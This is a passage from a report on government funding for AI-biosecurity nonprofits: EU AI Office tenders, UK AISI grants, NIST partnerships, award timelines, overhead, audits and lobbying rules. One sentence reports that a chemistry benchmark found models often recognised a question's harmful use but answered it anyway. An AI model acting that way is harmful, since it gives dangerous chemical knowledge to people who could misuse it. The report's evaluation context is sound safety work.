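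The European Commission has a more lasting reason to buy evaluations. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office monitor general-purpose AI models and evaluate them for risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. It needs evidence to do this, and it decided to buy some of the expertise from outside.

In April 2025 the Commission announced a €9.08 million tender, divided into six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Organisations could bid for each lot separately. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The table shows the budget for each lot, taken from SamuelK (2025), *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

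| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2.00 million |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.80 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20 million |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI models that act on their own | €1.08 million |

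When the Commission opened the bidding on 10 July, its estimate for the whole tender had risen to €9.33 million. Bidders had until 25 August.

The work in the first five lots is broader than NIST's list. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks suppliers to hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a disaster could happen and what level of risk should cause concern. They must then fit existing public tests into that framework and build new ones that stay private to the Commission. They must also write a standard procedure for assessing risks, brief officials regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies when the Commission asks.

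This is one of the few government purchases of something close to policy research. A group that studies threats and advises officials but does not write benchmarks could contribute to the workshops and briefings. But the advice has to serve the AI Office's own work, so the contract would not fund a campaign for a new law.

### Who won the biological lot

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The subcontractors are GovAI, which will help model threats; Nemesys Insights, which will advise on weapons; and Equistamp, which will do engineering for the tests. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced the result on 2 February, more than five months after bids were due. The work will last three years.

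SecureBio will supply its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It will also check the quality of tests, compare AI models' scores with those of human experts, and build software that makes evaluations easier to run. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for such work, after the NIST award.

Selling an existing test is an efficient way for a nonprofit to earn government money, because it has already paid most of the cost of writing the questions. But the sale may not bring in enough to pay for the next test. Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve, so SecureBio will need to keep developing new ones whether or not a government has ordered them.

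Neither winner's announcement gives the contract's value or the partners' shares. The €1.8 million budget is the best guide, but the final price could differ because the tender's total estimate changed and bidders may have offered to do the work for less. Some of the money may also depend on how many extra studies the Commission requests.

If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, it provides €600,000 a year for six organisations. If the three partners split that equally and paid the subcontractors nothing, each would get €200,000 a year. SecureBio's share could be higher, because biology is its speciality and it has four substantial areas of work. But the lot also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and FAR.AI has to manage the project and do its own red-teaming. Even the full €600,000 would have covered only a modest part of SecureBio's 2024 budget.

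A three-year contract is still easier to plan around than a single order from NIST. It gives SecureBio a continuing relationship with a regulator that will have to keep evaluating new models. It could also help SecureBio in later bids, because EU buyers usually want proof of similar work. SamuelK, who works for a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, says a bidder needs at least one significant project to cite.

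SamuelK's other advice may explain why the partners bid together. SamuelK's rule of thumb is that an organisation with fewer than 15 people should join a larger partner, one with 15 to 50 might be able to bid alone, and a bigger, established one can do so more easily. These figures are a practitioner's judgement, not official limits, and SamuelK's firm benefits when more organisations bid. But a group of small nonprofits can offer a range of skills that none of them has alone.

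SamuelK also complains that EU contracts on AI tend to go to the same large consultancies, which know the paperwork better than the subject. Lot 1 is a counterexample, but Lot 5 went to a group that includes Technopolis, an established policy consultancy, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Lot 5 covers broad social questions on which consultancies have long advised governments. Specialist nonprofits may have a greater advantage in biology, where a buyer needs people who can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

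American nonprofits seem able to take part in this kind of EU work, since FAR.AI lists SecureBio as a full partner in the consortium rather than a subcontractor. Subcontracting may be an alternative where the rules bar a country's organisations from bidding directly. FAR.AI leads Lot 1 and also has a subcontract to red-team models for Lot 4, which covers manipulation.

### Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

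UK AISI has offered grants as well as contracts. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI safety and security research, with awards of up to £200,000 per project. Nonprofits and researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and the institute planned to announce the winners within 12 weeks, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

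The fund is closer to ordinary philanthropy than the NIST and EU purchases are, because applicants propose their own projects. In a July notice, the AI Security Institute (2025) set a minimum grant of £50,000 and welcomed good ideas outside its priority areas. The fund also gives priority to projects that would not happen without its support, and a nonprofit that had just lost a major donor could honestly say this of its own projects.

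Biological evaluations would fit the fund's aim of preventing AI misuse, but no biology award is known. The fund covers many other subjects, including human control of autonomous AI systems and failures in financial systems and energy grids. At £200,000 each, £5 million would pay for 25 projects, perhaps only a few of them in biology.

In the July notice, the institute answered no when asked whether the opportunity suits voluntary organisations, charities and social enterprises, although the launch announcement had invited nonprofits to apply. The answer may be a mistake on a standard procurement form. A charity considering a similar fund should check the full rules before deciding not to apply.

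The grants are too small to replace a main funder. The maximum grant would have covered roughly three weeks of SecureBio's spending in 2024, though it would matter a good deal more to a group as small as IBBIS. A grant could still pay for a well-defined study, such as having virologists take a new test to provide a human score to compare with an AI model's.

### Direct contracts in the UK

The British government can also hire an organisation without a competition if it believes nobody else can do the job. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversees UK AISI, gave SaferAI a contract worth £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) cites an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and records a single bid.

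SaferAI's contract is not specific to biology, and it is small enough that, after SaferAI's other costs, it would probably pay for one specialist for less than a year. It is interesting mainly because the government paid a nonprofit to examine the government's own work. Few organisations have studied how to assess the risks of frontier models, so a small group with real expertise can win such a contract without a large bidding team.

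DSIT has also signed a much larger direct contract, worth £720,000, with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). The contract pays for work on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks for which UK AISI provides the secretariat. Mila had helped produce the two previous editions. Under the new contract, it had to find, employ and pay the writers, editors and designers, so the money was not free for Mila to spend on its own research.

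A nonprofit cannot plan on contracts like these, because there is usually nothing to apply for. The government has to know the organisation already and decide that no other organisation could do the work. Publishing good research and advising officials may improve a nonprofit's chances, but the nonprofit needs other money to do those things first.

More public money for biology may come from the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million in public funding, 20 times the whole Challenge Fund. How much of it reaches independent nonprofits will depend on how much work the lab buys from outside rather than doing itself.

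### Work that institutes get without paying

Government institutes do not have to buy every test they use. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the NIST AI centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

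The two sides worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a government laboratory and an outside organisation to do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and information, but it cannot legally give its partner money. Scale therefore had to find funding for its part of the work. The partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared.

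Scale had good reasons to accept these terms. It sells testing services to governments and companies, so a benchmark made with a government institute is useful publicity. It also gained access to the government's knowledge of security threats. When Scale asked which area to start with, the government chose chemistry.

An AI-biosecurity nonprofit could seek a similar agreement and might gain expertise and influence from it, but it would need a donor to pay its staff for a year or more. Unpaid agreements could also lead institutes to buy less. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build more tests in any area the government cares about. If Scale offered to do the same for biology, NIST might have less reason to order question sets from SecureBio, although it could still want tests from an organisation that doesn't sell services to AI developers.

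Nonprofits already give the institutes free advice. In October 2024 NIST asked the public how it should assess AI models designed for chemistry and biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) recommended that NIST develop three evaluation methods, including a standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A policy centre that responds to such a request may influence how the government tests AI, but it has to cover the cost from its other funding.

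NIST also runs an AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which outside organisations supply datasets and, according to NIST, receive careful measurements of how leading models perform on them. This could save a nonprofit the expense of running the models itself, but it would still have to pay for the dataset.

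## How long does a government award take, and what does it cost to run?

A nonprofit that has just lost its main donor needs money within months, and a first government award rarely comes that quickly. NIST ordered biological evaluations from SecureBio six and a half months after announcing the purchase, and SecureBio had registered as a federal supplier long before. Agencies also tend to pay only after the work is done, so the nonprofit has to cover salaries in the meantime.

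### From registration to first payment

A typical US research award goes through eight steps:

1. The nonprofit registers on SAM.gov, the government's free database of suppliers and grant recipients. This often takes a couple of weeks, and the nonprofit must renew its registration every year.
2. The agency publishes an announcement or a request for bids.
3. The nonprofit sends a short abstract or white paper, if the agency asks for one. BARDA aims to reply within 30 to 90 days.
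4. If the reply is encouraging, the nonprofit writes a full proposal, with a work plan and a budget that justifies each cost.
5. Reviewers judge the proposal and the agency decides whether it wants to fund it.
6. The two sides negotiate the price, the reporting dates and the ownership of the results. The agency may also check the nonprofit's accounts.
7. Both sides sign, and the agency commits money.
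8. The nonprofit does some of the work, sends an invoice and waits for payment, often for about 30 days.

An agency can tell an applicant at step five that its proposal has been selected and still be months away from signing. If the negotiations fail, the agency normally owes the applicant nothing.

The best official figures on these delays come from *Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO measured how long the Defense Department took from inviting offers to signing, for contracts and orders worth more than $250,000. The table gives the median in days for each fiscal year.

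| Value of the contract or order | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to less than $50 million | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| $50 million or more | 185 | 223 | 250 | 255 |

For all sizes together, the median fell from 41 days to 32, as Federal News Network reported.

A small nonprofit should not plan on waiting only four or five weeks. GAO counted both new contracts and orders under existing ones, and an agency can usually reorder from a supplier it knows much faster than it can agree on a new research project. The figures also leave out grants, the agency's planning before it invites offers, and the wait for payment after it signs a contract.

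Some awards have taken far longer than the medians. DTRA took about 20 months from inviting bids for STEP 2.0 to awarding the contract, more than twice the 2022 median for the largest contracts. The European Commission announced the winners of its biological lot more than five months after the bidding deadline. UK AISI set a shorter target of 12 weeks for its Challenge Fund.

In a separate review of research awards to small businesses, GAO found that some agencies had delays because they had no standard procedure for reviewing proposals and too few staff dedicated to issuing awards. Nonprofits aren't eligible for those awards, but they probably face similar delays with other awards.

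Congress can add to the delay. A temporary funding law that President Trump signed in September 2026 funds agencies at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Agencies tend to issue new awards slowly under such laws, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

Foundations do not publish comparable medians, and their speed varies a lot. At the fast extreme, Fast Grants, a philanthropic fund for COVID-19 research, promised decisions within 48 hours in 2020. A large grant from a careful foundation can take months. But a foundation that already knows an organisation can often decide without a competition, and it usually pays in advance.

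### Accounts, audits and security

Before an agency signs a cost-reimbursement contract, under which it repays what the supplier spends up to a limit, it has to check that the supplier's accounting system is adequate. In an older audit of DARPA, the Department of War Office of Inspector General told the agency to remind its staff of this requirement. (The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.)

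An adequate accounting system has to record costs separately for each award, and staff who work on several projects need timesheets that show how they divided their hours. The accounts must also separate allowable costs, which the government will repay, from unallowable ones such as fundraising and entertainment. For grants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR Part 200* (2026) sets out tests for whether a cost is reasonable and belongs to the project, and some spending needs the agency's written approval in advance.

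An organisation that has relied on general support may have none of this. It will probably need better software and at least part of an experienced bookkeeper's time. A fixed-price contract requires less, because the agency pays an agreed sum for an agreed result. But if the work takes longer than expected, the nonprofit must cover the extra cost.

A nonprofit that spends $1 million or more in federal awards in one fiscal year must also have a special audit of how it used the money, according to *Audit requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules. The total is easy to misjudge because it includes federal money received through a university or state government and can include federal contracts, according to *Updates to the Single Audit Threshold* by the accountancy firm James Moore. SecureBio's $331,800 order from NIST would not have reached the threshold on its own.

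Smaller nonprofits typically pay $15,000 to $50,000 for the audit, according to the website PolicyRisk. This is a rough guide, since the price depends on how complicated the accounts are. A nonprofit can charge a fair share of a required audit's cost to its federal awards, but it has to find an auditor with the right experience.

Defence contracts also bring cybersecurity rules. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors protect the information they receive or create. Level 1 covers ordinary contract information that is not meant for the public. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, whose handling and release the government restricts even though it is not secret. The estimates below for small organisations come from the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

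| Check | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment | $5,977 a year |
| Level 2 self-assessment | $37,196 over three years |
| Level 2 certification by an outside assessor | $104,670 over three years |

If the nonprofit had no other defence work to spread the cost across, a Level 2 self-assessment would use about 9% of a $400,000 contract, and a certification about 26%. Outside IT specialists, at $260 an hour, account for about two-thirds of the cost of the initial self-assessment.

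These figures cover only the assessment. The department assumed that contractors already had the necessary security in place, because older rules required it. A nonprofit new to defence work would also have to pay for that security, which could easily cost more than the assessment.

The Department of War was due to start requiring outside certification to win many contracts on 10 November 2026. It suspended the requirement in July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) states that contractors and subcontractors must still protect the information and assess themselves.

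The rules may change again. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

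The suspension saves a nonprofit less than you might think from the table. EDUCAUSE, an association for university IT staff, points out that institutions would still have to pay for the security measures (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). It adds that they would face more legal risk if the department relied on self-assessments, since a wrong one could lead to a lawsuit for making false claims to the government. EDUCAUSE represents institutions that want lighter rules, but both points seem right.

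EDUCAUSE also complains that officials put these security requirements into contracts that involve no restricted information. A nonprofit should therefore ask, before it signs, what restricted information the project will use or produce. A research grant from DTRA would usually fall outside the CMMC programme, which the department designed for contracts.

Classified work is even harder to enter. To get clearance, a nonprofit needs sponsorship from a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance. It then needs cleared managers and a security officer, and approved premises if it will keep classified material on site. The process often takes months, and clearance limits what staff can later discuss in public. Most work in this field is unclassified, so clearance is rarely worthwhile for a small nonprofit.

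### Who pays the overhead?

Rent, management and accounting are indirect costs, since no single project causes them. The government pays for them by adding a percentage to a project's direct costs, such as its researchers' salaries.

To negotiate a rate, a nonprofit adds up its allowable indirect costs for a year and divides them by its direct costs, leaving out items such as major equipment. A nonprofit with $800,000 of indirect costs and $3.2 million of direct costs would have a rate of 25%. It sends the calculation and its accounts to one federal agency, usually the one that gives it the most money. That agency checks the figures and agrees on a rate with the nonprofit, which other agencies will normally accept. The rate is often provisional, and the two sides settle any difference once the year's actual costs are known.

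A newcomer normally can't negotiate an indirect cost rate until it has won an award. Education Department rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, give a grantee 90 days after the award notice to submit a rate proposal. Other agencies' deadlines are similar.

A nonprofit without a negotiated overhead rate can charge a default rate of up to 15%. This rate applies to most direct costs, but only to the first $50,000 of each subaward the nonprofit makes to a partner. Agencies can't impose a lower rate unless a law or regulation requires it, according to the Department of Energy (2024). NIH went back to a 10% default in April 2026, according to MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*.

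A nonprofit can't use the default overhead rate for cost-reimbursement contracts it signs directly with the federal government. It has to justify its actual overhead instead, which is one more reason a first contract can take longer to negotiate than a grant.

Many nonprofits have overheads above 15%. SecureBio's administrative spending in 2024 was about 26% of its other spending. The government defines indirect costs differently from tax filings, so this figure is only a rough guide to how large the gap could be. On a grant with $300,000 of direct costs, a 15% rate would bring in $45,000, while overhead at 26% would come to $78,000. A donor would have to cover the remaining $33,000, or the organisation would have to spend less on management.

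Because an award's ceiling is fixed, a higher indirect cost rate leaves less money for direct costs. A $400,000 grant covers about $348,000 of direct costs at a 15% rate and $320,000 at 25%. A nonprofit that negotiates a realistic rate therefore has to promise less work for the same money, which may make its proposal look worse than one from a competitor that can pay its overhead from other funds.

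These rules seem fairly stable for now. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed rewriting the federal grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal keeps the 15% default and the $1 million audit threshold, Nonprofit Brief reports. It also keeps the system for negotiating rates, because Congress has asked for more analysis first, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. The September funding law blocks the rewrite until 11 December 2026.

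### A $400,000 award paid in arrears

Suppose a nonprofit wins a $400,000 grant for ten months of work, starting on 1 January. Established grantees can usually draw money shortly before they spend it. But this nonprofit is new to federal work and its financial systems are weak, so the agency reimburses its costs only after it has spent the money.

The project costs $40,000 a month: $30,000 for three people's salaries and benefits, about $4,800 for other direct costs, and about $5,200 for overhead at the default rate. The nonprofit pays its bills on the last day of each month, sends an invoice in the middle of the next month and receives the money 30 days later. The last column shows what happens if the agency returns the January invoice for corrections and pays it a month late.

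| End of month | Spent so far | Received if every invoice goes smoothly | Still owed | Still owed if the first invoice is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| February | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| March | $120,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| April | $160,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| October | $400,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
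| November | $400,000 | $360,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| December | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Even if nothing goes wrong, the nonprofit has to carry $80,000 in unreimbursed costs for most of the year. One rejected invoice raises that to $120,000, or three months of the project's costs.

If the nonprofit keeps the three staff on its payroll during four months of negotiation before the grant starts, it spends another $120,000. Some agencies let grantees charge costs from the 90 days before an award to the grant, but the nonprofit can't recover that money if the award never comes. In the worst case, it would have spent $240,000 by the end of March, or 60% of the grant's value, without receiving anything.

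Borrowing is a partial solution. At 10% interest, a loan to bridge the gap in a year without late payments would cost about $5,000, and federal grants generally don't cover that interest. A bank may also hesitate to lend to an organisation that has few assets and has just lost its main donor.

The nonprofit also has to cover any overhead the award doesn't pay for. If its true overhead is 25% of its direct costs, it loses about $35,000 this way over the ten months. A loan is enough to cover the delay in payment, but the government never reimburses the missing overhead, so the nonprofit needs a gift to cover it.

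SecureBio's surplus of about $3 million in 2024 would easily have covered these sums, if donors had not earmarked the money for other uses. An organisation with ten staff and little in reserve might have to turn the grant down. A nonprofit that starts applying after its main funder leaves will be spending its reserves just when it needs them to cover the costs of a government award. Winning a small first award while philanthropic money is still coming in would be much safer.

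### Faster routes

A government agency can make awards quickly. In December 2024, DARPA made 42 awards at a two-day event in Washington, where 77 invited applicants presented projects that combined AI and biology. The awards were for $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 each and totaled $6.3 million, according to DARPA (2024). The whole process took longer than the event, because the winners had already gone through a round of white papers.

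Of the event's 42 awards, 29 went to organisations that had not worked with DARPA before. Most winners were companies or universities, but at least two were small research nonprofits, Speculative Technologies and Tatta Bio. Small nonprofits have done worse in the larger programmes of IARPA and DTRA.

The awards were made quickly, but they were small and did not provide steady funding. The average award was $150,000, which would have covered less than two weeks of SecureBio's 2024 spending. DARPA also chose the themes, such as health and biomanufacturing, and none was specifically about preventing biological threats. A nonprofit could use such an award to test an idea and get to know the agency, but would need other money to keep going.

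DARPA made these awards as other transactions, which are exempt from most procurement rules and can pay fixed sums when a project reaches agreed milestones. This can spare a nonprofit much of the cost accounting, and a payment at the start would shrink the cash-flow gap. But the nonprofit gives up some standard contract protections, including the usual legal procedure for disputes. A lawyer who can negotiate good terms may also be expensive.

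DARPA's general biology announcement, now closed, also offered a 30-day fast track for smaller awards, with a limit of $2 million. That limit would hardly have constrained most AI-biosecurity nonprofits.

Working under a larger organisation can also save time, especially if it already has its award, because the agency has by then chosen the project and signed. The lead organisation also handles most of the government's paperwork. If the lead holds a grant, the nonprofit can usually charge the default overhead rate. At MIT, for example, partners without a negotiated rate can charge up to 15% on most recent federal awards, but only 10% on those from NIH.

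The partner still has to meet many of the same requirements as the lead, such as protecting restricted information on defence contracts. It also depends on the lead for work and often for payment, and usually can't turn to the agency if the lead pays late. In the example above, a lead that took an extra month to pass on each payment would raise the usual gap from $80,000 to $120,000. A nonprofit with little cash should ask for payment in advance, or at least for a fixed payment date that doesn't depend on when the government pays the lead.

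## What may a nonprofit say and campaign for while it takes government money?

A US nonprofit can lobby and campaign while it holds a government award, as long as it pays for the lobbying with other money. Charity law also limits how much any US charity may lobby. Officials sometimes also try to control speech that a recipient pays for with private money, but the Constitution usually prevents that.

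Government money could replace some of a nonprofit's research budget, but not its lobbying budget. A nonprofit that has lost its main donor may therefore be unable to pay for campaigning, even if it is free to campaign.

### Charity law

Most American AI-biosecurity nonprofits are 501(c)(3) charities, which lets donors deduct their gifts. These charities may not support or oppose candidates for office. They may lobby as long as it is not a "substantial" part of their work, and they may do unlimited public education, as Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz explain in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004).

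"Substantial" is vague, so tax law lets most charities opt for a fixed limit on lobbying spending instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $4 million a year could spend up to $350,000 on lobbying. It could use no more than a quarter of that limit, or $87,500, to urge the public to contact legislators.

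For these purposes, lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation. A report that sets out the evidence fairly usually doesn't count, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. Comments on an agency's proposed regulation don't count either. Much of what biosecurity policy groups do therefore falls outside the limit.

Private foundations may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but a charity may lobby with a foundation's general support. This is another reason unrestricted funding is hard to replace.

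Some charities set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) that can lobby without a spending limit. Donors can't deduct gifts to it, and it can't receive federal grants if it lobbies. So the charity would have to hold the grants itself and keep its money separate from the sister organisation's.

### What federal money cannot pay for

The Byrd Amendment, a 1989 law, generally bars recipients of federal awards from using federal money to influence officials or members of Congress over the award or continuation of such funding. It applies to contracts, loans and cooperative agreements as well as grants (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2025, *Presidential Memorandum Focuses on Lobbying by Federal Contractors and Grantees*). SecureBio, for example, couldn't use NIST's money to lobby for a second order. Recipients of larger awards must certify that they comply, and must disclose certain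 lobbyists they pay with their own money to help win the award.

Campaigns for a new biosecurity law fall mainly under federal cost rules, not the Byrd Amendment. A nonprofit can't charge a grant for attempts to influence federal or state legislation, whether it contacts legislators itself or urges the public to do so. It can charge for a factual presentation on a subject directly related to the grant if a legislator or committee has asked for one.

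Cost-reimbursement contracts with most nonprofits use the same cost rules. Companies and some large nonprofit contractors, such as Battelle, follow a similar rule written for contracts. The health department's awards, including BARDA's, carry an extra restriction from Congress that also covers attempts to influence state and local regulations.

A nonprofit can't charge lobbying to the government as overhead either. It has to treat a lobbying campaign as a separate activity with its own share of rent, management and accounting costs. If overhead is 25% of direct costs, a campaign with $100,000 in direct costs needs $125,000 of private money.

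The current administration has shown more interest in enforcing these rules. In August 2025 President Trump told the attorney general to investigate whether grantees were illegally using federal money to lobby, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Improper Use of Federal Grants* (2025). The attorney general had 180 days to report on progress, but the administration does not appear to have published any results.

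Holland & Knight (2025) warned that investigators could use public disclosures, Byrd certifications and the terms of grants and contracts. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, expected closer attention to grantees that lobby or do politically controversial work in its article *Federal Grantee Political Activity and Lobbying Placed Under the Microscope*. Both firms sell compliance advice, but a grantee that lobbies legally would still be wise to keep records showing that its lobbying is legal.

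### The proposed limit on issue advocacy

The grant rules that the Office of Management and Budget proposed in May 2026 would restrict more than lobbying. Grantees could not use federal money for "issue advocacy or public messaging" unrelated to the award's objectives, according to EducationCounsel's *Overview & FAQs of OMB’s Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). They also could not use it to register voters or to influence state officials on unrelated matters. They could still do all of this with their own money.

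A newspaper article about the dangers of AI-designed viruses could count as issue advocacy even if it mentioned no bill. Grantees would also be unable to use grant money to pay for membership in groups that mainly lobby or advocate, according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, a summary by NAICU, an association of private colleges. Agencies could restrict which types of nonprofit may apply, for example by separating 501(c)(3) charities from 501(c)(4) groups.

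Alliance for Justice's *The OMB Rule Proposal That's Got Nonprofits Talking* warns that the limit on advocacy could have a "chilling effect", especially on organisations that receive or want federal grants. The alliance organised a joint objection from more than 100 groups, which argued that the proposal ignores nonprofits' role in informing policymakers and the public, according to the League of Women Voters' *Comment on Proposed OMB Uniform Guidance Revisions*.

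These groups are professional campaigners, but their worry is reasonable because officials would decide which messages are unrelated to a grant. A nonprofit with a grant to improve DNA screening software could argue that an article on screening policy is related, but a cautious finance manager would probably pay for the article with donor money or drop it.

Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that the proposal drew almost half a million responses and that opponents threatened to sue. Nonprofit Brief reports that the law blocking the proposal until 11 December passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. These large majorities suggest Congress might extend the block, though both votes were also about keeping the government open.

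Some of the proposal may take effect anyway. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists, reports that some agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, removed provisions that were based only on the proposal.

### Where the Constitution draws the line

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that stopped clinics with federal family planning grants from using the funded projects to counsel patients about abortion or to promote it. The Court reasoned that the government may choose to pay for one activity and not another. The clinics could still discuss abortion through separate programmes that used other money.

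A 2003 law on HIV/AIDS went further by requiring most organisations that received money under it to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some health groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and limit what the groups could say at privately funded events.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down the requirement as it applied to American groups, by six votes to two. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by using its money to control what recipients said outside the programme it was paying for.

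An agency can therefore refuse to pay a nonprofit to campaign for DNA screening. It normally can't make the nonprofit promise not to campaign with its own money, or require it to adopt the agency's opinion. The Trump administration accepts this distinction in the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), where it defends its limits on what grants may fund by arguing that recipients remain free to express themselves outside the award.

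Another proposal, from the General Services Administration, is harder to reconcile with that argument. The agency runs SAM.gov and wants to change what organisations certify when they register there. EducationCounsel reports that the change would restrict recipients' conduct outside federally funded programmes. The proposal, still pending in June 2026, targets diversity programmes and immigration, among other issues, but it could set a worrying precedent for biosecurity groups.

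Foreign nonprofits have less protection. In 2020 the Court held that the government could enforce the prostitution policy against foreign affiliates of American groups, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Swiss foundation such as IBBIS probably couldn't rely on the 2013 decision.

Even an American nonprofit may find its speech rights hard to enforce. The First Amendment limits government retaliation against contractors for what they say, but the nonprofit would have to show that the agency stopped buying because of its speech. That would be difficult under an agreement like SecureBio's with NIST, which did not guarantee any orders.

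### Example: a campaign for mandatory DNA screening

Suppose a charity that spends $4 million a year has a cost-reimbursement contract to test AI models for a federal agency. Congress is considering a bill that would require DNA manufacturers to screen every order, and the charity wants it to pass. The contract pays for 60% of a virologist's time, and an unrestricted gift pays for the other 40%.

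The virologist can lobby for the bill during the two days a week that the gift covers. The charity should record those hours separately and pay for the related travel and overhead from the gift. The virologist can't lobby during the three days that the contract covers, even if agency officials privately support the bill.

| Activity | Can the contract pay? | Can private money pay? | Does it count towards the tax limit on lobbying? |
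|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a balanced study of screening rules | Only if it is part of the agreed work | Yes | Usually not |
| Give a committee facts it has requested about the contract's subject | Often | Yes | Usually not |
| Comment on a screening regulation that an agency has proposed | Only if it is part of the agreed work | Yes | No |
| Ask a senator to vote for the bill | No | Yes | Yes |
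| Urge the public to write to Congress about the bill | No | Yes | Yes, under the lower limit |
| Lobby the agency to renew the contract | No | Yes, with possible disclosure | No |
| Endorse a candidate who supports screening | No | No | Charities may not do this at all |

A $125,000 campaign would fit within the charity's $350,000 lobbying limit under tax law, but only $87,500 of it could go towards urging the public to contact Congress. The charity may also have to register as a lobbying organisation and report what it spends.

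The charity can tell senators that it tests AI models for the government. It shouldn't suggest that the agency supports the bill, or use restricted information from the contract as evidence. It should check the contract for a publicity clause before the campaign starts.

A fixed-price contract would allow a little more freedom, because the charity could normally keep any surplus and spend it on lobbying. But a small contract seldom leaves much.

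The proposed limit on issue advocacy is aimed at grants and cooperative agreements, according to Potomac Law's *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients*. It could still affect this charity, because the charity's contract uses the same cost rules. If it did, the charity couldn't use contract money for a public talk in favour of screening, even if the speaker never mentioned the bill.

If the unrestricted gift ended, the virologist would have no paid time left for lobbying. The charity would have the same legal rights, but it would have to find another donor or stop the campaign.

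### The British clause that never took effect

In February 2016 the Cabinet Office announced a new clause for government grants, due to take effect on 1 May. It would have barred recipients from using grant money to try to influence Parliament, the government or political parties, or to seek changes in laws and regulations. Ministers cited work by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, which had argued that the state was paying charities to lobby it.

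The clause covered only the grant money, but its wording was so broad that a researcher with a grant to study a policy might have broken it by telling a minister that the policy was failing. Universities and scientific bodies objected, and in April the government said it would exempt the research councils and national academies. Later that month, it paused the whole clause.

In December 2016 the government published grant standards instead. These still bar recipients from using grants for paid lobbying, including by their own staff. But recipients may use grant money to give evidence to parliamentary committees and reply to consultations that are relevant to the grant. They may also give officials independent, evidence-based advice if it fits the grant's objectives.

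Under the 2016 clause, a group with a grant from UK AISI might have hesitated to tell officials that its results supported mandatory DNA screening. The standards probably allow it to pay for that advice from a relevant grant, but not for a campaign to persuade MPs to vote for a screening law.

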